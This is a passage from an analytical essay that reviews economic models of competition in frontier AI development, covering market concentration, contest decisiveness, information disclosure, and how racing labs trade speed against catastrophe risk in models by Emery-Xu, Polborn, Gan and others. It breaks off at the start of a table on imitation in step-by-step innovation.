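Before DeepSeek's success, some economists expected a few companies to dominate the market. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than two. The usual argument is that training a model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the company with the most users has the lowest average cost.

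Goldstein and Salib answer that the fixed cost should be judged relative to the size of the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for answering users' questions and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. A second company with a modest share of such a market could pay for its own model.

OpenAI's early growth fits this view. Its computing capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion to more than $20 billion, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*. Revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. If size brought a large advantage, revenue per gigawatt might have risen, although two years of data from one company are weak evidence.

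Anthropic's prospectus makes the fixed costs look more serious. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months. That $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The total covers serving customers as well as research, so it isn't all a fixed cost. Still, a newcomer would need enormous capital to compete at the frontier, even if it could match a six-month-old model cheaply. Goldstein and Salib also leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, and accept that those markets look more concentrated than the market for models.

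A large user base could also give the leader better training data. Goldstein and Salib think this advantage has mattered less since companies began to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. Engineers can create such problems without having many users. But Goldstein and Salib accept that data from real work could matter again, for example if a model learned an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's actions.

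Evidence of customer lock-in is mixed. Goldstein and Salib expect users to keep paying for several models because each is better at something, which would protect every company's sales without producing one winner. At Anthropic, the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months of 2026, which suggests that large buyers can move quickly. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies also compete with Anthropic and may have a stronger hold on those customers than it does.

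### Models that companies keep to themselves

These figures might not show the most important possible advantage, which is using AI to speed up AI research. A company could use a model internally for months without earning revenue from it or entering it on a leaderboard. Rivals could not distil it through a public service, but they might still steal it or hire people who had worked on it.

Anthropic expects that it may soon reach its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, according to its amended prospectus, as reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It bases this on internal measurements and its expectations for the next generation of models, and says that no existing model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic also admits that it was slow to notice a large speed-up in its own research and might be slow again. Outsiders who rely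 on released models would probably notice even later.

Holding back its best model would cost a company sales, and large computing bills give it a reason to sell. But this pressure may be weak in the short run. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, almost twice its computing commitments for the following 12 months. It could therefore keep a much better model to itself for some time if it expected the lead to be worth more than the lost sales.

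## Races in which a small lead does not decide the winner

In the standard model, the team with the highest performance score is certain to win, however small its lead. But research involves luck, and a weaker team may find the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore rebuild the model for two states competing to develop a dangerous military technology. At first they change only how performance affects who wins.

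### What decisiveness does

A contest success function is a formula that turns competitors' performance into their chances of winning. If two states perform at levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. Only the difference between the two levels matters, so economists call this a difference-form function. When m = 0, every race is a coin toss. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 55% of the time at m = 2, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the smallest lead wins for certain, which is the rule in the standard model. Luck can also affect the date on which each competitor finishes, as in Gan's calibrated model.

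Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a new technology is an improved version of an old one.

Decisiveness matters because it determines how much a state gains by cutting corners. Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and both choose safety s. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth es, where e is enmity. In the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, the cut makes its technology more dangerous, at a cost of ε/2. The gain and the cost balance at

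s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1.

In the standard model, two such states take no precautions and disaster is certain. With m = 5 and full enmity, they choose a safety level of 0.4.

When neither state knows any capabilities, the equilibrium is

s = μ/(2e(F(μ) − F(0))), up to a maximum of 1.

F(μ) is the chance that the most capable state possible beats a random rival, and F(0) is the same chance for the least capable one. With infinite m the difference between them is 1, and the formula becomes the standard one for two teams. The two formulas give these risks of disaster at μ = 1 and full enmity:

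| Decisiveness m | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Risk with no information | Risk when both know they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 31% | 60% |
| 10 | 73% | 42% | 80% |
| Infinite | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness when states have no information or only private information, unless the risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that a race with unlimited decisiveness is riskier than one with almost none. In their simulations of that case, risk climbs steeply as decisiveness (m) increases, then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

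Two states that consider losing as bad as a disaster still take full precautions if luck mostly decides who wins, so bitter enmity and a single winner are not enough to make states underinvest in safety.

It is hard to say how decisive competition in AI development is. Companies have often overtaken one another, which suggests that small leads don't settle much. But m measures how much a competitor gains by giving up safety, and a company could lose its lead every few months and still reliably win customers by shortening its testing.

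### When public knowledge makes a race safer

Public information makes states more careful when they are far apart and more reckless when they are evenly matched. In the standard model, this recklessness makes public information riskier than private information when enmity is high and skill matters enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information becomes the safer of the two as a small lead becomes less decisive.

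In a simulated race with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6, and private information is riskier when m is below 6. The standard model gives a risk of about 49% with either kind of information at these values, so the difference comes entirely from m.

As m falls from a high level, states become careful more slowly with private information than with public information, because cutting safety becomes less useful against a level rival but more useful against a distant one. If two states perform equally well, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points at m = 20 and by 2.5 points at m = 10. If their performance differs by 0.2, the same cut adds only about 0.4 points at m = 20, but about 1 point at m = 10. With public information, most of the danger comes from level rivals, whose temptation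 to cut safety shrinks in proportion to m. With private information, a state doesn't know how far away its rival is and must average over all the possibilities, so the average benefit of cutting safety changes little.

Lower decisiveness also lets the weaker and usually less careful state win more often, which makes the race more dangerous. In most cases, the reduced temptation to cut corners outweighs this added danger. Having no information remains at least as safe as having private information at every level of decisiveness.

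Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast accurately how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war, and higher enmity would have had the same effect.

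Their example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the claim that a state that wrongly thinks it is behind will race. However, the evidence covers how many missiles the United States built, not whether it neglected safety in building them.

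The practical advice is to disclose capabilities while progress is uncertain and to be more careful about disclosure near the end of a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype can raise risk, because states act on how decisive they believe a lead to be. If they think progress is rapid and certain, they will cut corners even when it is not.

### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

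Roussel and colleagues use the same contest function for two states that can each either pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their measure of uncertainty, σ, equals 1/m. For equally capable states, where the loser of a safe race gets nothing, the table shows how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the value of a safe win, before a state prefers to pause.

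| Decisiveness m | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 times | 8.9 times |
| 5 | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |

Between the two thresholds in each row, there are two equilibria, one in which both states pause and one in which both race, and the outcome depends on trust. Halving decisiveness lowers both thresholds, so states will pause even if they fear catastrophe less.

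Unequal states may choose differently from each other. If m = 10, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, then the leader pauses and the laggard races. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, but the leader is far enough ahead to accept its smaller chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a behavioural experiment, and its survey of earlier contest experiments notes that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win.

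### Danger from the loser's system

Emery-Xu and colleagues then drop the assumption that only the winner creates risk. They measure overall safety as

γ × (the winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (the loser's safety),

where γ is between 0.5 and 1. The standard model has γ = 1. At γ = 0.5, the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's.

Risk rises partly because laggards take fewer precautions. With public information and infinite decisiveness, the laggard's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard chooses 0.05. If both systems count equally, overall safety is 0.275 instead of the leader's 0.5, even if neither state changes its behaviour.

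The states take fewer precautions, because part of the benefit of a state's precautions now goes to its rival if the rival wins, and a state at full enmity places no value on that. With no information, the equilibrium safety level (before the cap at 1) is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). At full enmity and γ = 0.5, this halves the safety level. With μ = 1 and m = 5, the risk of disaster then rises from 31% to 66%.

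With private information and less than full enmity, weak states become more careful, since their precautions now matter even if they lose. Moderately strong states become the most reckless, and they win more often, which raises the overall risk. With public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues ran simulations at m = 5 and m = 10 and found that risk again rose as the loser's system mattered more. If decisiveness is also high, risk can approach its maximum even when enmity is low.

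The averaging formula probably understates the problem. If each of two systems has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the average is 10%, but the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 19%.

### Competing with technologies that already exist

The model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) has no arrival date. Every developer has a version of the same technology and chooses how much freedom to give it, such as what an AI system may do without human approval. More freedom makes the technology stronger but also makes a catastrophe more likely. The catastrophe strikes everybody if the least restricted system crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance.

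If no catastrophe occurs, the developers use their technologies against one another. A developer whose technology has strength x wins with probability

x^α / (the sum of x^α over all developers),

where α plays the part of decisiveness. This formula depends on the ratio between strengths, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues use the difference. Against one rival, a technology that is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time at α = 3 and 95% at α = 30. Polborn notes that these chances can also stand for shares of a market, so the model doesn't need a single winner either.

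In any equilibrium without randomised choices, all developers choose the same restrictions. A developer with tighter restrictions than a rival can make its technology stronger by loosening them to the rival's level. This adds no risk, because the rival's system already determines the danger. Only a developer whose restrictions are already the loosest has to weigh a stronger technology against a greater chance of catastrophe.

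The developer that values winning most determines how far developers loosen their restrictions. If it is willing to loosen its own further, the others follow, even if they fear catastrophe much more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a related effect, in which a state cuts back on safety because its rival is less afraid of a disaster.

Polborn works out an example in which risk rises in proportion to the freedom given to the technology. With N developers, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

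1 / (1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)),

unless the technology's maximum possible risk is lower. Here π is the value that the most eager developer places on winning, where a catastrophe costs 1. At π = 0.1, a developer would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for a 10-point rise in its chance of winning.

| Developers | Risk at α = 3 | Risk at α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
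| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Developers choosing together would take no risk, because loosening their restrictions equally would leave everyone's chance of winning unchanged. When each chooses alone, they underinvest in safety even though nobody is trying to finish first. A temporary advantage in strength is enough to cause this if it brings a larger share of the prize. The figures are the best case, because total recklessness by every developer is always another equilibrium. If every rival has dropped its restrictions, a developer that keeps its own loses strength without preventing anything.

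The result depends on all the systems having the same threshold. If each system had its own unknown threshold, loosening restrictions to match a rival would add danger, and a cautious developer would have a reason to stay behind. Polborn also assumes that loosening restrictions is free. If greater strength required expensive investment, even very high decisiveness might not lead to total recklessness.

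In Polborn's model, two competitors are the worst case as long as π is at most 1, whereas in the standard model with no information, more teams mean more risk. The results differ because in Polborn's model a developer's carelessness can kill it whether or not it wins, and each extra rival makes a small gain in strength less likely to win it the race.

Polborn's later work with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues brings back the prize for arriving first, and in that model more firms mean more risk. When there are enough firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, a co-author, explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had left the market, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

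## How much of the hurry comes from the prize

A company might develop AI too fast because it wants to beat its rivals, or because much of the danger it creates falls on other companies. The economist Gan built a model that separates these two causes and calculates how much each speeds up the race. The model has a finish line but relaxes the assumption of a single prize, since a company that arrives late can still win and every company keeps a valuable business if no disaster happens.

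### What a month of delay is worth

In the model, three AI labs each develop their own system. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this the takeoff period. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the lab does. A lab always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research. It chooses once what share to use for making its models more capable, and the rest goes to serving customers.

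A lab that halves the share of its computing power used for research, from 50% to 25%, takes 22 months instead of 18. The delay is only four months because quadrupling the computing power for research just doubles the pace, and because a slower lab has more chips by the later stages.

The danger is that an AI system escapes human control. Using a capable system creates some hazard every month, and each step to a stronger, unfamiliar system adds more. Safety knowledge reduces both. In the model's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. The total hazard over the takeoff period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 0.01 means a probability of about 1%, and an H of 1.39 means 75%.

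Delay gives safety research more time to work, but it also leaves people exposed to each system for longer. The value of a month, V, is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. When every lab spends half its computing power on capability research, the extra knowledge lowers H by almost 0.11 and the longer exposure raises it by about 0.026, so V is 0.083, or 8.3%. The extra month would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. V is smaller for labs already going slowly, because they have removed most of the danger that more time could remove.

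### Three hurdles

Each lab tries to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B),

where H is the average of the labs' own hazard totals, T is the lab's arrival date and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Π is the prize, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is the business it keeps if there is no disaster. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all of them.

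The chance of winning depends on arrival dates. For each lab it is

e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all labs).

Economists call this a logit contest. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same function for two states, but with performance in place of arrival dates. Gan sets κ, the contest's decisiveness, at 0.075 a month. At that value, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

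How long a lab is willing to delay depends on what it loses by waiting and on how much of the safety benefit it takes into account.

- **A common rule for all labs.** If every lab waits a month, all payoffs come a month later, which costs a fraction r of their value. Nobody's chance of winning changes, and H falls by V. The labs together gain from waiting as long as V is at least r.
- **Separate choices without a contest.** Suppose a lottery awards the prize, so speed can't help anyone win it. A lab that waits a month still loses r. But its own system accounts for only one Nth of the total hazard, where N is the number of labs, so H falls by only V/N. The lab waits only if V is at least Nr.
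- **Racing labs.** A lab that waits alone also loses some of its chance at the prize. Take Π = 3 and B = 1, so that each of three level labs expects to end up with 2. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to 35.0%, which makes its expected payoff about 2.5% larger. In general the gain is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB). The lab waits only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which means that V must be at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

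Gan uses a discount rate of 3% a year, or 0.25% a month, and a prize worth half of the industry's value. The hurdle is then 0.25% a month under a common rule, 0.75% without the contest and 8.3% for racing labs. A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if the delay removes at least 33 times as much hazard as the labs would require if they decided together. Business stealing accounts for 7.5 points of the 8.3%, because a lab that moves ahead takes its extra chance of winning from its rivals without adding to the prize.

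### Removing the prize and removing the shared danger

The hurdles determine how fast the labs go. The results below describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

| Situation | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
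| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Most of the risk disappears without the contest, even though the labs still have a finish line and each still ignores two thirds of the danger it creates. Making the contest half as decisive lowers the risk almost as much as a common rule that may delay the finish by at most 12 months, which leaves a 47% risk.

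Halving the prize's share of the industry's value has the same effect as halving decisiveness, because only the product of κ and π affects the hurdle. The prize doesn't have to go to one lab, since the formulas stay the same if p is a lab's share of the market instead of its chance of winning all of it. Labs hurry in this model because they gain more by arriving earlier, and a market with several winners can reward speed just as strongly.

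The share of the hurry that comes from the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Racing labs run a 75% risk, and a common rule lowers it to 6%, a gap of 69 points. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab instead first had to count all the danger its own research creates, while still competing for the prize, the hurdle would be r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.75% a month, and the risk would fall to 33%. Removing the contest after that would close the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap.

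The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A racing lab's gain from finishing a month sooner is 2.75% of its expected payoff. Since the lab counts only a third of the hazard, it behaves as if that gain were three times as large, which gives the hurdle of 8.3%. With either cause alone, labs would spend about 3% or less of their computing power on capability research. It is therefore misleading to say that 91% of the race comes from the prize, because getting labs to count the danger to others would also remove more than half of the risk.

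### What one careful lab achieves

A voluntary promise to go at the common pace would not last in this model. At that pace, a month of delay lowers H by only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% a racing lab would need to make the delay worthwhile, so each lab would gain by speeding up again.

If one lab kept its promise anyway, the other two would slow down a little, from 50% research to 35%. With one competitor out of contention, each of the others already wins about half the time, so an extra month's lead raises its expected winnings by a smaller proportion. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement if every lab kept to the same pace. This response depends on a large prize. With three labs, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up if the prize is worth less than three times the business each lab keeps.

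Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a careful firm can influence its rivals in a race to reach AGI first. A firm that credibly commits to more safety gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off (UChicago Harris, 2026). The researchers find a similar result for a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. The commitment has to be credible, and a lab can easily reverse an announcement that it will be careful.

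### If every lab published its findings

Leaks and copying are usually a reason to doubt that a lead will last. Gan considers the case where capabilities spread perfectly because every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All labs would then work from one shared frontier, which would advance at a pace set by their average research effort.

If labs shared their findings, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Labs would also stop disregarding the danger to others. When findings are private, a lab that does more research gets all of the time it saves but counts only a third of the hazard it adds. When findings are shared, its extra research speeds up the whole group by only a third as much. The time it saves and the hazard it counts shrink in the same proportion, so it compares V with r, as the labs would under a common rule. Research would fall to 0.06% of computing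 power without any agreement on speed, whereas removing the contest alone would leave it at 0.33%.

Real releases differ from this. Gan notes that a lab that delays a release keeps a head start for the length of the delay, that labs keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. By the contest formula, a six-month lead, about the lead the best closed models have over open ones, still raises a lab's chance of winning against two evenly matched rivals from 33% to 44%. Releasing a finished model also reveals much less than publishing the research behind it.

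The result also leaves out two drawbacks of openness. The model includes only the danger that AI escapes control, not the harm that criminals or hostile states could do with published methods. It also assumes that research costs nothing apart from its effect on the race. If labs had to pay for discoveries that rivals received for free, each might wait for the others to make them, which would slow progress further but could also leave useful research underfunded.

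The same logic can work on a smaller scale. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and to publish the results. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research, but a company that used this share to make its models more capable would be using its own computing power to produce results that benefit every competitor too. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misuse all of it, and later rise to something like 25%.

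### More rivals

In the standard model, more teams usually mean more risk. Gan gets the same result in the baseline for two reasons. With each extra lab, every lab takes a smaller part of the danger into account and has another rival whose customers it can take. In the table below, the research share (third column) stops at 95% because the other 5% goes to safety.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe | Hurdle if each lab's system has a fixed hazard |
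|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% | 7.5% |

The baseline assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same no matter how many labs there are, so each of five labs adds less danger than each of two. It is at least as natural to assume that every new system brings its own danger. A lab then counts the same hazard from its own research whether it has one rival or four. The hurdle in that case, shown in the last column, peaks at three labs and then falls, so a fourth lab can make each of the others more careful. Total risk still rises with the number of labs, from one to five, in every case Gan calculated, because more labs are running dangerous systems.

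This version explains why Polborn found two competitors to be the worst case when working alone. A lab's temptation to speed up has the same mathematical form in both models, and is proportional to

(N − 1) / (N² + Nv),

where v is the value of the prize divided by what a competitor has at stake in avoiding disaster. If v is below 1, the temptation is greatest with two competitors. At the v of 3 in Gan's baseline, it is greatest with three. The two models differ in how danger adds up. In Polborn's, an extra competitor adds no risk of its own unless its system is the least restricted. Where every lab's system can fail separately, extra labs bring extra danger even if each of them behaves better.

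In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power, so five labs have more in total than two. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can instead hold the industry's resources fixed. As more firms divide those resources and shift toward speed, AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Breaking up an AI company would therefore increase the danger even if it added no chips to the industry.

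Their finding that firms may race at an expected loss applies only above a critical number of firms. With fewer firms, a firm gains on average from achieving AGI. Racing at an expected loss can make sense when losing the race would be worse. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, a disaster is worth −2 for every firm, and any AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. The firm that builds AGI gets −0.2 on average, while a firm whose rival builds it gets −0.8. Both firms would prefer that nobody built it, but each would rather build it than leave it to the other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion about when to deploy AGI. In its model, a larger shared catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy at an expected loss.

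Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance that AGI is disastrous reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on safety as well as on capability. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in such a market. Dziuda, one of the economists, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. UChicago Harris adds that the model may explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety.

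### How far the numbers can be trusted

The 91% figure depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The assumptions of three labs, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% risk come from the AI Futures Project, which said it was "highly uncertain" and offered them "for the sake of example". Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to make the model produce that result. At that pace a month of delay is worth 8.3%, of which impatience and the neglected danger explain only 0.75%, and the model attributes the remaining 91% of the total to the contest.

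This calculation would count any other reason to hurry, such as fear of a foreign government or a wish to cure diseases sooner, as a larger prize. The result also depends on the discount rate. If labs discounted the future at 33% a year, the model would reproduce the same race with no contest. At 8% a year, the contest would still have to explain about three quarters of the hurdle.

The assumed danger has an even greater effect, because labs need little reason to hurry if hurrying isn't very dangerous. If a full-speed takeoff has a 25% chance of catastrophe, a month of delay is worth only 1.7%. Removing the contest first then closes 69% of the gap, removing it last closes 20%, and the average is 44%. At a 15% chance, removing it first closes only 35%. Below about 12%, labs would spend at least half their computing power on research even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys in which the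 median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than ones that do. In reality, labs would set their pace according to their own beliefs about the danger. If their leaders think the risk is small, the labs may be racing for reasons that have little to do with the prize.

Other changes matter less. When Gan varied the takeoff from 9 to 36 months with κ fixed, removing the contest first still closed 91–92% of the gap. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, however, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed 50%, because they do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as they can.

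#### Safety research

In the standard model, teams underinvest in safety by cutting precautions, but in Gan's model the safety share is fixed and they underinvest by going too fast. Gan tests what happens if every lab must raise its safety share from 5% to 25%. Racing labs respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research instead of serving customers, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety share brings it to 4%. Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If it works 25% better, the risk would be 63% at an unchanged pace, but it is 66% because the labs go faster. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, will not slow the race.

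If labs could choose their own safety share, they might move the computing power that serves customers into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in this model.

The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making steady progress. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

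#### Customers

At full speed, each lab uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, but the revenue doesn't count towards its payoff. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), does measure the value of what customers receive, but as an index of services rather than revenue.

Revenue could push labs to slow down or to keep racing. A lab that cuts its research can sell the computing power it frees, which makes slowing down cheaper. The AI Futures Project relies on this when it proposes that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. But customers may leave a lab whose models fall behind, as Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 suggests. A common rule would protect labs from the loss they would suffer by slowing down alone.

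#### The end of the danger

The model includes no danger after the finish. Gan suggests that an AI better than the top human experts, if still under control, might help make its successors safe. Leaving out later danger gives labs a reason to hurry even without rivals, because finishing sooner means fewer months of exposure. If the danger continued after the finish, finishing early would not end it, and a month of delay would probably be worth more.

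#### A common rule that nearly stops research

The common rule with a 6% risk allows labs to spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which nearly halts progress at first. It continues only because computing power keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months the labs have about 2,900 times as much as they started with, so 0.06% of it is more than their entire initial stock. Someone would have to keep paying for those chips for almost six years, even though models barely improved at first, and Gan doesn't model who would do so or why.

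The rule also maximises only the labs' expected earnings. It leaves out customers' gains from better AI, which would favour a faster pace, and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, which would favour a slower one. It therefore measures how far competition pushes labs from their joint interest, but it is a poor guide to how fast society would want them to go.

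## Competition without end and the effect of imitation

In Gan's model, labs still race towards an end point. By the 1990s, economists who study industrial competition had dropped the end point from some of their models, because firms usually keep competing after each innovation. Firms in these models choose only how much to spend on research and make no choice about safety. The models are still useful for AI because they show how much effort firms make when a rival is close or far behind, and how copying changes that effort.

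### Races with several stages

The first step was to divide the race into stages, so that a firm could be ahead or behind before the end. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two players advance towards a finishing line, and the first to reach it wins an indivisible prize. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and otherwise the rival affects it only in the first stage. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it starts from the line.

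This result suggests that a company with a clear lead has no need to hurry. Luck changes that, because a follower who might catch up has a reason to keep trying. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, add uncertainty about how research will turn out. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find the same pattern in a two-stage patent race, where both firms increase their research if the follower catches up. Close rivals race hardest in these models, as in the standard AI model, but these races still end with a prize.

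### Races that never end

When a race has no finish line, economists can ask whether the gap between two firms tends to grow or shrink. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993), the market tends to move towards whichever situation gives the two firms the greater joint payoff. Suppose a leader earns 10 a year and its follower nothing, while two level firms earn 3 each because they undercut each other's prices. Together the firms earn 10 when one leads and 6 when they are level. A leader loses 7 if its rival catches up, whereas the follower gains 3, so the leader has more reason to spend and the gap tends to last.

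Budd and colleagues show by simulation that research costs can make the laggard work harder than the leader, even when every other influence favours the leader.

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) concludes that competition is not generally fiercest when firms are closest. A firm in this model invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a durable lead, and also when it is behind, to regain the lead and stop its rival from pulling further ahead. This weakens the prediction that close rivals are the most dangerous, because a company with a comfortable lead may speed up to make that lead permanent.

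Laboratory evidence partly supports both sides. *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (2008) reports experiments on endless research races in which participants invested most when they were close to their rivals, contrary to Hörner's result. But in most versions of the experiment, the races settled into entrenched leadership, so an endless competition can still produce a lasting winner.

### Escaping a close rival

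*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) brings copying into the theory through a model of economic growth. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or separated by some number of steps. A follower can close the whole gap with one success, but it must draw level before it can take the lead. Firms pay for a higher chance of success, and each further increase costs more than the last. A follower may also catch up by copying, at a rate h that doesn't depend on its spending.

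Earlier growth models usually implied that competition and copying discourage research, because both reduce what an innovator earns. Aghion and colleagues point out that a firm compares its profit after an innovation with its profit before it. In the example above, a level firm gains 7 by moving ahead, and a follower gains 3 by drawing level. If a price war wipes out the profits of level firms, the gain from moving ahead rises to 10. Fiercer competition therefore pushes level firms to do more research to escape it, while a follower does less because its immediate gain from catching up falls to zero. The follower still does some research, because drawing level gives it a chance to lead later.

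Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested how competition affects investment in a laboratory game where pairs of participants paid for a chance to move one step up. Leaders earned a monopoly profit and laggards earned nothing. Tied players shared the whole monopoly profit, half of it or none of it, depending on the version. When tied players earned less, they invested more and laggards invested less. The drop in laggards' investment was larger when the game had an 80% chance of ending after each round than when it had a 10% chance. A company that is behind may give up sooner if it expects the contest to end soon.

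### The two effects of imitation

Copying shortens the life of a lead, which makes leading less valuable. It also brings firms level more often, and level firms do the most research. The simplest version of the model shows how the two effects combine. In this version, a leader can never be more than one step ahead, so it does no research. Let x be the number of successes a year that each level firm's research brings on average, and y the same number for a follower. Research at rate x costs bx²/2 a year, and r is the interest rate. With profits of 10 for a leader, 3 for each level firm and 0 for a follower, the equilibrium is

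x²/2 + (r + h)x = 7/b

y²/2 + (r + h + x)y = 3/b + x²/2.

The first equation adds h to the interest rate. A level firm discounts the value of a lead more heavily if its rival will soon copy that lead, so faster copying lowers x. The industry is level for a share (y + h)/(2x + y + h) of the time. The frontier moves only then, at a rate of 2x because both firms are pushing it.

The table uses r = 5% and b = 20, invented values that show the pattern. With these values, research that brings one success a year on average costs as much as a leader earns.

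| Average time to copy a lead | Successes a year for each level firm | Share of time the firms are level | Advances of the frontier a year |
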